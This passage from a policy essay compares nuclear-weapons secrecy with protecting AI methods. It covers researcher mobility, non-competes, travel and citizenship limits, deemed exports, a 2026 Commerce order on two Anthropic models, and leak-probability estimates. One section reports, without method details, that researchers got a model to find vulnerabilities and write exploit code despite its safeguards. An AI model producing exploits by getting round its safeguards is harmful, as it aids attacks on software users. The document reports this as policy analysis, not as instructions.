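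Even the definition would be harder to write for AI, partly because so many people do this research. A researcher who makes training cheaper may be improving a translation program and a dangerous model at the same time, whereas a physicist knows when she is designing a bomb. Suppose the government copied its 1972 notice and told AI researchers to report sensitive discoveries before publishing them. If only 1 percent of the roughly 258,000 AI papers published in a year came from American researchers and fell under the rule, officials would have to review about ten every working day.

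Officials would also have to keep the definition current. Mark and Scher estimate that ordinary procedures allow up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, usually 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more for a final review. The total is up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. At the pace of 2012 to 2023, the computing power that language models need for the same performance would halve in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these procedures, which would save time but give researchers less chance to object to a bad definition.

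A statute limited to model weights would avoid most of these problems. Weights are easy to recognize, a company can restrict who copies them, and the First Amendment probably doesn't protect them.

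## Freedom to leave: one controlling state and a competitive labor market

An engineer who leaves Google DeepMind for Anthropic takes much of what she has learned with her, most of it lawfully. Trade secret law forbids her to share confidential methods, but it lets her use the skill and judgment she gained in her old job. An American nuclear weapons designer can't move to a competitor this way, because no rival in the country can lawfully hire the designer for that knowledge.

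How much people fear dismissal depends on what their next job would pay. Suppose a weapons designer earns $180,000 and could earn $130,000 as an ordinary engineer. Losing the government's trust would cost that person $50,000 a year. An AI researcher who earns $1 million, and whom a rival would hire next week for $1.2 million, would lose no income by being fired. If her knowledge would save the rival $20 million in computing costs, the rival could offer her a very large raise and still save money.

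A government controls only the lawful buyers in its own country. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, copied uranium centrifuge designs in the mid-1970s and took them home, where he ran an enrichment program.

### Who left the Manhattan Project

Workers often quit the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein reports that contractors had recorded over 560,000 departures by the end of 1946, compared with about 610,000 hires. Some people left because their part of the job was finished, but turnover was also high during the war.

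| Workforce | Average monthly turnover | Implied average stay | Resignations per dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford construction | 20% | 5 months | 3 |
| Oak Ridge construction | 17% | 6 months | 2 |
| Oak Ridge plant operations | 6.6% | 15 months | 1.3 |

The implied stay is a rough calculation that treats all workers as equally likely to leave in any month.

Twenty-six percent of those who resigned from construction jobs at Hanford gave illness as the reason, 14 percent had found another job, and only 2 percent complained about wages. Robert Bubenzer, a supervisor there, remembered loneliness and heavy drinking, and said it was "almost like being in prison". The Army built dozens of recreational facilities at Hanford and Oak Ridge to reduce discontent, and one Oak Ridge contractor held a "stay on the job" rally.

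So these workers did have a competitive labor market, but other employers wanted them as carpenters and pipefitters. Nobody would have paid a carpenter extra for what he knew about Hanford, which was usually very little. Some of the builders did not know they were working on an atomic project.

The plant operators at Oak Ridge are a harder test, because they handled the equipment. At a turnover rate of 6.6 percent a month, more than half of them would have left within a year. They could have told a foreign intelligence officer something about the size and layout of the plant, but not much about how it worked, because nobody had explained that to them.

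Wellerstein gives no turnover rate for Los Alamos, where it would matter most, but scientists could leave there too. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came with the British mission, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, but they let him go on condition that he not tell his colleagues why. After the war, many leading scientists went back to universities.

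High turnover among builders did little damage, perhaps because they knew so little, but the scientists knew a great deal and most of them still kept the secrets. Universities hired them for physics they could publish, so they didn't need to sell a bomb design to earn a living. They also faced severe legal penalties, and many believed in keeping the secrets. It is hard to tell how much each reason contributed.

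### Soviet closed cities

The Soviet Union restricted leaving much more tightly. It built ten closed cities for nuclear weapons work, fenced them and left them off public maps. The weapons laboratory at Sarov was called Arzamas-16. In the early years, residents needed permission even to visit relatives outside, and officials seldom granted it. In return, the state gave them better food and housing than most Soviet citizens had.

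The restrictions could outlast the job. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, lost his access to secret work in 1968 after his essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom appeared abroad. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, about seven years after he left weapons work, the government refused to let him travel to Oslo on the grounds that he knew state secrets.

This system relied on a state that could pay its scientists and guard its borders. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, weapons scientists sometimes went months without wages. In 1992 Russian authorities stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia then set up a center in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, in effect outbidding others who might have hired them.

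### Movement between AI companies

AI companies constantly compete for each other's researchers. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Zeki, a data company whose counts Stanford HAI also uses. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. The ratio can fall because hiring slows or because more people leave, so it doesn't measure the share of staff who leave each year.

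Of those who left Google DeepMind over the latest 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Suppose 100 people leave in a year and ten of them know a particular training method. If those ten choose employers as the others do, Anthropic can expect to gain two or three of them, Meta about two and OpenAI one or two. Even a method that few people at a company know can therefore reach three competitors within a year.

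In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how widely it had made such offers. Companies also hire whole teams. According to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026), Google DeepMind agreed to pay roughly $100 million to hire more than 20 researchers from the startup Contextual AI, including its chief executive, and to license its technology. That is at most about $5 million per researcher, including the license.

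Senior AI researchers can also start a competitor, whereas nobody could found a private bomb laboratory in the United States. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, lists several researchers who have started one: Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, runs Safe Superintelligence; Mira Murati, formerly its chief technology officer, runs Thinking Machines Lab; and David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence.

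*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of about 535 million employment records to trace moves between publicly listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of companies took 73 percent of the AI workers who moved in 2022, up from 56 percent in 2010.

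The leading companies kept changing, however. Li and colleagues scored each company by how many AI workers it attracted, giving more weight to workers who came from other high-scoring companies. In the United States, about 27 percent of the companies in the top tenth dropped out of it each year, compared with under 10 percent when companies were scored on other kinds of workers. A company that gains its rivals' knowledge by hiring their workers may therefore lose its lead in hiring fairly soon.

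Li and colleagues also found that companies with more central positions had somewhat higher market values the following year, after accounting for their size and number of AI workers. One explanation is that new hires bring useful knowledge, which economists call "learning by hiring". Another is that promising companies attract both investors and staff. The study can't separate the two because it doesn't measure knowledge transfer directly. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't publicly listed, and ends before most of the recent competition for researchers.

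### Reaching rivals without reaching the public

A method that spreads from one company to another through hiring can stay secret from everyone else. The hiring company has usually paid a lot for what the researcher knows, and it gains nothing by sharing that with its other competitors.

Over the last few years, the leading AI companies have published less about how they train their models, even as researchers moved between them. This suggests that free movement does not inevitably lead to public disclosure.

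Some of the knowledge a researcher takes to a new employer is almost impossible to trace. Suppose she knows that her old employer spent months on an approach that failed. She never suggests it at her new job, so the new employer saves the cost of those experiments, and no document or line of code shows where the saving came from.

Hiring still makes public disclosure somewhat more likely, because it spreads each method to more companies, any of which might publish it. The risk is greatest when a researcher moves to a company or university that publishes its work. So a government that wants to keep a method from the public could tolerate a lot of movement among secretive companies, but a company that wants to keep its lead over competitors could not.

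### Non-compete clauses and garden leave

Some employers try to delay these moves with a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where most frontier AI companies are based, has refused to enforce most of these clauses since 1872. Some other states let an employer block a move by arguing that the employee would inevitably use its secrets in the new job, but California's courts reject that argument. A California company can sue over a stolen method, but it generally can't stop a researcher from joining a rival immediately.

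Freedom to leave may be good for innovation even though it is bad for secrecy. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers could carry know-how from one firm to another. Massachusetts enforced non-competes at the time.

Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, gives employers more power. Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains that British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, length and area. Former Google DeepMind employees told Business Insider in 2025 that staff working on the company's Gemini models often had six-month non-competes and that senior researchers could have year-long ones. TechSpot reports that the company put some of them on garden leave,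 paying their full salary while keeping them from working elsewhere.

Nando de Freitas, a former Google DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that employees contacted him every week in despair, asking how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. He urged people not to sign such contracts. Google called its terms standard market practice, according to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*.

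A year's delay matters a lot in a field where methods go out of date so quickly. By the time a senior researcher can start at a rival, other companies may have matched much of what she knows. Garden leave keeps a rival from openly employing her while her knowledge is fresh, though it doesn't stop her from talking to people in the meantime.

Employers in Britain may lose some of this power. In November 2025 the government proposed several reforms to non-competes, including a complete ban like California's and a ban for people below a certain salary. One suggested threshold was £125,140 (Global Workplace Insider, 2025), which would do little for senior AI researchers, who presumably earn more. The competition regulator, the CMA (2026), supports combining a salary threshold with a legal limit on the length of non-competes above it. A short enough limit would affect AI companies much more. In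 August 2026 the reform was still a proposal, according to Slaughter and May's *Labour markets in the spotlight* (2026).

### Movement between countries

The net flow of AI researchers and developers to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a summary of one chapter of its index. The summary describes this as the number moving to the United States, but the chart in the full chapter by Stanford HAI (2026) shows arrivals minus departures. The net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. These appear to be monthly averages, so the United States gained roughly 310 people in 2025, about one for every 700 AI authors and inventors already there.

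Net flow is a poor guide to how much knowledge leaves a country. A net gain of 26 people could mean 30 arrivals and four departures, or 1,030 arrivals and 1,004 departures. Only the people who leave take American secrets abroad, and the published figures don't show how many left.

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), from the European policy institute Interface, compares the professional profiles of about 1.6 million AI workers in September 2025 with a similar snapshot from April 2024. For the first time in Interface's data, more of them were moving from the United States to Europe than from Europe to the United States. This is compatible with the small net gain Stanford HAI found for the United States, which can lose people to Europe while gaining them from India and Canada.

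Over the same period, the share of AI workers in the United States who earned their first degree in China fell from 10.6 to 7.7 percent. That share also fell in France and Singapore. Interface attributes this partly to China's efforts to attract its researchers back. But a share can fall just because other groups grow, and the share trained in India rose from 15.6 to 19.0 percent.

Interface's count includes ordinary software developers and people in nontechnical jobs who are interested in AI, and its data barely cover China. The figures show that AI workers cross borders easily, but they don't measure how many of those workers know anything worth protecting.

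### China's limits on travel

China has begun to treat some of its AI researchers more like nuclear scientists, whose foreign travel it has restricted for years. In May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, government agencies told some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval before going abroad. Those told included founders, researchers and executives. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer.

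Since September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives have needed approval even for short trips, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, which relays a later Bloomberg report. It is unclear whether this applies to the families of everyone on the list. Researchers who travel have a strong reason to come home if a relative stays behind.

A separate regulation took effect on September 15. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets officials bar citizens from leaving if they break export control or technology transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no limit for this one. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing, but they need not tell the person if doing so might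 harm national security.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the rules give the authorities broad powers, and that outsiders will learn how those powers are used only when there are actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). But the lawyers 宋 and 管 point out in *841 号令深度解读* (2026) that the regulation does not require everyone to get permission to travel. The approvals Bloomberg described must therefore rest on some other authority.

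These controls are narrower than the Soviet ones. Nothing in the reports suggests that Alibaba researchers are barred from joining DeepSeek, so Chinese companies can still learn from each other by hiring each other's researchers. The state is trying to keep the knowledge in the country rather than in any one company. Someone under a travel limit can still send a method abroad in a message, but would find it much harder to take a job there.

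The limits could also drive people away. Bloomberg notes that engineers who want an international career may go abroad earlier, before the government considers them important enough to restrict. Chinese researchers already working abroad have a similar reason not to return. China could then protect more of its existing secrets but have fewer researchers to make new discoveries.

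## Foreign nationals and access by citizenship

China limits its AI researchers' travel to keep their knowledge in the country. The United States has a different problem, because many of its AI researchers come from abroad. Nuclear weapons work offers a mixed precedent. Foreigners did a lot of the work on the first bomb, but now only US citizens can normally get a Q clearance.

### Foreigners on the Manhattan Project

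Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in December 1942. The US government had classed him as an enemy alien until that October. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, worked in the same laboratory. Leslie Groves distrusted Szilard so much that he wanted to intern him, but the secretary of war refused. At Los Alamos, Hans Bethe ran the theoretical division. He had lost his university post in Germany under the Nazis and become a US citizen in 1941.

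After Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to pool their work on the atomic bomb, about two dozen scientists from the British mission went to Los Alamos, several of them refugees. Otto Frisch, an Austrian, had to become a British subject first, which officials arranged in about a week. Joseph Rotblat wanted to keep his Polish citizenship, and Groves let him come anyway.

Britain had earlier kept Frisch out of secret radar research because he was an enemy alien. He worked instead on uranium with Rudolf Peierls, another refugee. In March 1940 they showed that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235, which was a more important secret than the radar research.

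The United States admitted these people because few physicists anywhere understood fission and the project had no time to train replacements. Most of the refugees had fled Germany or its allies, so they wanted to win the war and were unlikely to help the enemy. The Army also controlled their travel and read their mail. None of this stopped Klaus Fuchs from spying for the Soviet Union, which was then an ally.

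### The 1946 cutoff

After the war, the United States needed foreign help much less. American laboratories had the designs, the plants were running, and many of the refugees had become citizens. Sharing also looked more dangerous. In February 1946, while Congress was writing the Atomic Energy Act, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. In March, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the Canadian part of the project. The Senate committee handling the bill changed the title of its information section from "dissemination" to "control".

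The Act barred exchanges with other nations on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Its rules on Restricted Data also barred sharing weapons information with them. The Act made no exception for Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec agreement, which Roosevelt had kept secret.

The cutoff stopped official exchanges, but members of the British mission remembered what they had learned. In January 1947 Britain secretly decided to build its own bomb, and William Penney, who had been part of the mission, led the work. Britain tested the bomb in October 1952. Congress allowed close cooperation on weapons again in 1958, after Britain had developed a hydrogen bomb.

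The Act excluded foreign governments and their citizens, but not Americans born abroad. Edward Teller, born in Hungary, and Stanislaw Ulam, born in what became Poland, worked out the design of the American hydrogen bomb in 1951. In 1955 another Hungarian-born scientist, John von Neumann, became a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. The government could therefore give only citizens access and still keep its most valuable immigrants.

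### How much AI research depends on foreigners

Georgetown's CSET estimated that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security. That figure is much higher than the share of non-citizens because it includes people who have since become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Nobody appears to have published the share of non-citizens at any frontier AI company.

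Citing the Global AI Talent Tracker from the research group MacroPolo, Just Security also reports that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. It adds that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. That figure probably refers to a much smaller elite, because so many China-educated researchers work in China that it can't be true of the whole field.

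Workers educated in China make up a smaller share of the wider AI workforce. By Interface's count, under 8 percent of AI workers in the United States had a first degree from China in 2025. A rule excluding Chinese nationals would therefore affect a small fraction of all AI workers, but probably a much larger fraction of those who know the most valuable methods.

Excluding such people can also help the country they came from. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, had a clearance and advised the US military during World War II. The government revoked his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, kept him from leaving the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he led its missile development.

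### The deemed-export rule

US export law already restricts what some foreign researchers may see at work. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as sending it to the engineer's home country. Lawyers call it a deemed export. A company has to work through several questions:

1. Is the information controlled? The rule covers source code and technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use certain products. Published information is generally exempt.
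2. Is the recipient a "foreign person"? Citizens, green-card holders, and people with refugee status or asylum are not.
3. Does the company release the information? Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department does not count a brief look at an item, or a merely theoretical chance of access, if it doesn't reveal the technology.
4. Which country counts? It is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.
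5. Would sending the information to that country require a license? Exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers nationals of China.
6. If so, the company applies for a license for that one person and submits a résumé. Until the department decides, the company must keep the person away from the controlled work.

A green-card holder normally can't get a Q clearance but needs no export license. The export rule also starts from a person's country, whereas clearance investigators consider the whole person.

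Companies that make aircraft, chips or weapons have long managed these limits with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see what. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and regular self-evaluation in these plans.

AI makes such a plan harder to write. An Indian engineer on a work visa might test an unreleased model at an American AI company and ask it how to fix a fault in a jet engine's turbine blades. If the model's answer includes a detailed manufacturing process that export law controls, the company may have exported that process to India, even though none of her colleagues gave her a restricted document and the answer didn't exist until she asked.

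An aircraft company could have kept the same process in a locked file and recorded who opened it. Just Security recommends that AI companies log what employees ask their internal models and what the models answer. In this case, a plan might work as follows:

1. The company vets her before giving her access, as it would anyone who uses unreleased models.
2. It keeps her off tests meant to draw out weapons information, unless she has a license.
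3. It trains her to stop and report any answer that looks controlled.
4. It logs the exchange, so that staff can find the answer and report a violation if there was one.

The hardest part is deciding which law applies to the model's answer. The State Department has separate rules for military technology, and its policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. A company can't always predict whether an answer will count as civilian or military, so Just Security expects that some employees would have to stay off certain weapons tests. They could still use the model for other work.

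### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. An administration official told Axios that the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another official called export controls "a last resort", according to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

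At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including through deemed exports. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the key sentence and reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

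The letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the letter applied equally to a Canadian hospital, a French student and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company argued that the flaw was too narrow to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a fair and transparent process set by law. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time.

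Anthropic also reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. If so, barring foreigners from Fable did little to keep that ability from them. The government might still have worried that the method would expose stronger abilities, though Anthropic said the method had not done so.

The department relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to named organizations, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported more than 100 approved institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable stayed restricted.

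On June 30 he withdrew all the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation, which cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic had trained an additional filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Neither change concerned the nationality of users or staff, so the department seems to have used a rule about foreigners to make a company fix a product.

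### Whether the department had the power

Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users and a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the regulation concerns specific countries, so using it to restrict all foreign nationals worldwide was unprecedented.

It was also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export, since customers never receive its weights or source code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over some remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think it lacks that power now.

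The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. This argument is unconvincing, according to the Harvard Law Review, because export rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person might reconstruct the source code from it.

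The government's legal position is much stronger for employees who work directly with model weights, because the weights are probably controlled technology if any part of the model is. The order was therefore easiest to defend legally when applied to some of the employees Anthropic needed most.

Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick what his legal basis was and whether he would apply the control to other companies through a public process. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether the department had followed the consultation steps in the 2018 law.

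Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

No general rule on foreign access to models appears to have followed as of early December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's next major rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule depends on where a customer's company is based and who owns it, which a data center can check far more easily than each user's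 citizenship.

### Judging by citizenship

Supporters of citizenship limits point to the power governments have over their own citizens. In June 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee made this argument about the US national laboratories, citing China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work (IANS, *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs*, 2026). They also introduced a bill to limit access by people from adversary countries. Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits to the laboratories in fiscal year 2025, but much of the research there is unclassified, so these visitors did not necessarily have access to weapons secrets.

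The argument doesn't depend on most Chinese researchers being disloyal. A researcher may be honest when hired, and have no suspicious contacts, until an official back home threatens her parents. A background check would find nothing, but her citizenship is easy to verify and harder to hide than a meeting.

But a government can also threaten the parents of someone who has become an American. A citizenship rule would let that person in and keep out a Chinese citizen with no close family in China. It would also have missed Theodore Hall, George Koval and Aldrich Ames, who were all born in the United States.

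### Judging by contacts and conduct

Just Security proposes that a person's nationality could prompt further questions but would not by itself determine access. Its model is a provision in the military export rules that allows certain transfers if the employer screens staff for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, business ties there, and continuing contact with their agents or nationals.

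However, many Chinese researchers call their parents every week. If that counts as continuing contact with Chinese nationals, the review will flag nearly all of them, and the company will be judging by citizenship after all. If it doesn't count, the review will miss the relationships that a government could most easily exploit. Companies also have limited means to investigate, which is why Just Security strongly emphasizes the vetting help offered in Memorandum 11.

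A made-up example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a company has 500 researchers, 100 of them Chinese nationals, and that one in 1,000 Chinese nationals is a spy, compared with one in 10,000 of the others. The expected number of spies is then 0.1 among the Chinese nationals and 0.04 among the other 400 researchers. Suppose also that a review of everyone's contacts would catch 60 percent of spies and wrongly exclude about 30 people.

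| Policy | Researchers excluded | Fall in the expected number of spies |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude all Chinese nationals | 100 | 71% |
| Review everyone's contacts and exclude those flagged | about 30 | 60% |

The review does almost as well as the citizenship rule, and the company loses far fewer researchers. If the review caught only 20 percent of spies, the citizenship rule would do much better on security, but the company would still lose a fifth of its researchers to remove an average of 0.1 spies. Nobody has measured the spy rates or the accuracy of such reviews at AI companies.

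For most jobs, the contacts review seems the better choice, because researchers excluded by a citizenship rule can take their skills to a competitor abroad. The case for a citizenship rule is strongest for the few people who can copy model weights. One spy among them could do enormous damage, and a company could fill those jobs with citizens without losing many researchers.

### A citizenship rule in a commercial company

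A nuclear weapons laboratory decides who may enter before showing anyone a secret. The Commerce Department issued its order on foreigners' access to Fable three days after Anthropic had put it on sale around the world. Anthropic could not sort its customers by citizenship, so the order cut off Americans too. Sorting them may be easier next time, because HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

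Anthropic could have sorted its own staff by citizenship much more easily, because US employers must check every new employee's right to work, but excluding foreign employees would have meant losing their labor. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* said that so many foreigners work on frontier models that a general version of the order might make developing the models illegal. Administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US companies from frontier models but dropped the idea after the industry objected, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites.

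A company can't adopt a citizens-only rule on its own, because federal law generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over green-card holders and refugees unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

The government's order shut down two of the world's most capable models within hours, without a cleared workforce or a new statute. This worked because the models ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, but the order did not affect what Anthropic's foreign researchers already knew.

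As in 1946, allies lost access along with adversaries. DW, citing The New York Times, reports that the order could stop Anthropic's staff in Britain and Canada from using the models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that the episode will encourage other countries to develop their own models or rely on ones that anyone can download, many of them Chinese. It notes that a group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

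## Leaks: how the risk grows with the number of holders

Governments and companies use clearances, contracts and citizenship rules to make each person who holds a secret less likely to leak it. The risk of a leak also depends on how many people hold the secret and how long they must all keep it.

### The formula

Suppose every holder has the same probability *p* of leaking in any one year, whatever the others do. One holder then stays silent for a year with probability 1 − *p*. All *N* holders stay silent for *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*), so the chance of at least one leak is

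1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*)

When *p* is small, this is very close to 1 − exp(−*pNt*), where exp(*x*) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The product *pNt* is the average number of leaks to expect. If *p* is 0.0001, or one in 10,000 a year, the formula gives these results over ten years:

| Holders | Average number of leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
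| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

When the risk of a leak is low, doubling the number of holders roughly doubles it. Once a leak is nearly certain, adding holders barely changes its probability but makes it likely to happen sooner. The average wait for the first leak is ten years with 1,000 holders and one year with 10,000. That difference matters a lot to a company whose training method will be obsolete in two years.

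Holders and years have the same effect in the formula. A hundred people keeping a secret for ten years run the same risk of a leak as a thousand keeping it for one. AI companies benefit from this because their methods go out of date quickly. At the same *p*, 1,000 people have an 18 percent chance of leaking a method within two years, but a 99 percent chance of leaking a bomb design within fifty.

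The value of *p* in this example is made up. Sella Nevo used the same formula, also with an illustrative risk of 2 percent per person, to warn about giving 50 employees full access to model weights. The best-known attempt to estimate *p* from real cases comes from research on conspiracy theories.

### Grimes's estimate

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) examines whether a large group could hide something like a faked moon landing. It uses three real secrets that insiders had exposed. For each one, it assumes that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time the secret came out, and calculates the lowest yearly chance of a leak per person (*p*) that fits this assumption.

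| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes used the lowest of the three figures, about four in a million, to give the conspirators the best chance of keeping their secret. Even so, he found that a group must have no more than 1,257 members to keep the risk of exposure below 5 percent for ten years. With the FBI figure, the same calculation gives a limit of about 21.

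Grimes's formula differs slightly from the one above. He calculates the chance of at least one leak in a year, then treats it as the average number of leaks in a year. The two are almost equal for small groups but differ more for very large ones, where several people may leak in the same year. For a moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, he calculated that exposure would be 95 percent likely within 3.7 years. The simpler formula gives about 1.8 years.

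Three days after the paper appeared, a reader found a more serious mistake. Grimes's curves for shrinking groups rose and then fell, which would mean that a secret could come out and later become secret again (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*).

Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) fixed the mistake by adding up the risk over time instead of applying the final year's risk to the whole period. He had originally calculated that a one-time event would pass the 5 percent threshold with about 650 participants. The corrected figure was 1,328 participants over ten years, assuming an average age of 40. His main conclusions did not change, because they assumed groups of constant size. He used the corrected formula in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

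The correction did not improve the estimate of *p*. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins objected that three cases could not give a general value when one result was more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defense of Grimes's argument against conspiracy theories, which needs only a cautious low estimate. But Grimes did not offer the realistic estimate that someone would need to decide how many employees should know a training method.

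Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that Grimes's estimate of *p* could be too high or too low. Grimes studied only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the real *p* could be much lower. But he also counted entire institutions as holders, which could make his estimate too low. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's whole staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 people knew, *p* would be about 0.0004, a hundred times as high.

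Grimes acknowledged both problems and thought his headcounts made the estimate too low overall. He may be right, but there is no way to check which error is larger.

Hagen also reports an objection from the philosopher M Dentith, who pointed out that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. This matters less for AI, because anyone who can pass on a training method is a holder, however they learned it. Motive is a bigger difference, because the three whistleblowers thought their institutions were doing something wrong, whereas a researcher who knows a cheaper way to train a model will seldom feel that way about it. But a competitor might pay a lot for the information.

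### The spies at Los Alamos

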